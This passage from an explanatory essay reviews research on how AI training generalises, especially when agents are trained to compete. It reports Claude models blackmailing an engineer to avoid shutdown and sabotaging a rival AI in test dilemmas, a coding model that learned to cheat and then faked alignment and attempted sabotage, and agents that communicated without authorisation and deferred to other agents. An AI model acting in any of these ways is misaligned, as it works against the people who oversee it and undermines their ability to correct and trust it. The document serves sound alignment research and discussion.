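In the talk, Millidge admitted having no good answers about what to do, but suggested making as many AIs as possible care about people, so that they have a reason to band together against those that don't. Millidge also suggested connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part in AI society. A majority of AIs that care about people would help, but developers would first have to create that majority by some means other than competition.

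### Evidence from other kinds of training

Most experiments on how far training carries over did not involve competition, so they serve here as analogies. They are still useful because they tested the same models in situations unlike those used in training.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to reduce misconduct by Claude models, which in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotaged a competing AI's work. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

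One dataset looked quite different from the tests and showed a model advising users who faced ethical dilemmas. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests.

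Sanctions in a simulated world resemble the less successful method. An agent that overfishes gets the same fine whatever its reasons. If the analogy holds, agents could learn to follow the fishing rules almost perfectly and still behave badly elsewhere. A designer could try adding discussions of why the rules exist, but nobody has shown that this would work on agents that are also rewarded for beating each other.

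Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good conduct was partly tied to a particular character. Conduct that an agent learns as a villager or a fisher might likewise be tied to that role.

In one of their experiments, fictional stories about AIs behaving well, together with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. Similar improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning that didn't reward greed. But the reinforcement learning in Piche's games did reward it, and eroded the models' initial cooperativeness.

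Anthropic's researchers regard the general problem of getting good conduct to carry over to new settings as unsolved. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Earlier training also affects what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models different documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could end up with different values. A language model and a network that starts from random weights might therefore learn different things from the same competition, as might two language models with different earlier training. This limits how far results from berry and apple worlds apply to commercial systems.

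Bad conduct can spread further than good conduct. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and attempted sabotage. After ordinary safety training on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely stopped the wider misconduct, though the model still cheated.

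The coding model had no rivals, but it was in a similar position to an agent that finds a way to break a market's rules undetected. Such an agent might learn not just how to exploit one gap, but that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. Making it clear which tactics are a legitimate part of the game might limit the damage, but it might also teach the agent to use those tactics wherever it thinks it is playing a game. MacDiarmid's result doesn't rule this out.

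El and Zou's training was clearly competitive, and it made their models less truthful in most cases. The business training that Anthropic removed for Claude Opus 4.8 may not have been competitive. Both cases involved bad conduct, and neither tested whether honesty learned among agents would extend to people.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case in which cooperative habits spread too far. It attributes the agents' unauthorised communication during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to habits generalised from multi-agent training. Anderson similarly reports that OpenAI partly blames the agents' deference to one another on their training as subordinates. That training was cooperative, not competitive, and its exact role remains uncertain.

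If OpenAI is right, the agents generalised what they had learned about working together, but to agents that had no authority over them. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Ngo's plan would need something similar, because an agent that has learned to obey can serve people only if it can tell their orders from those of another agent.
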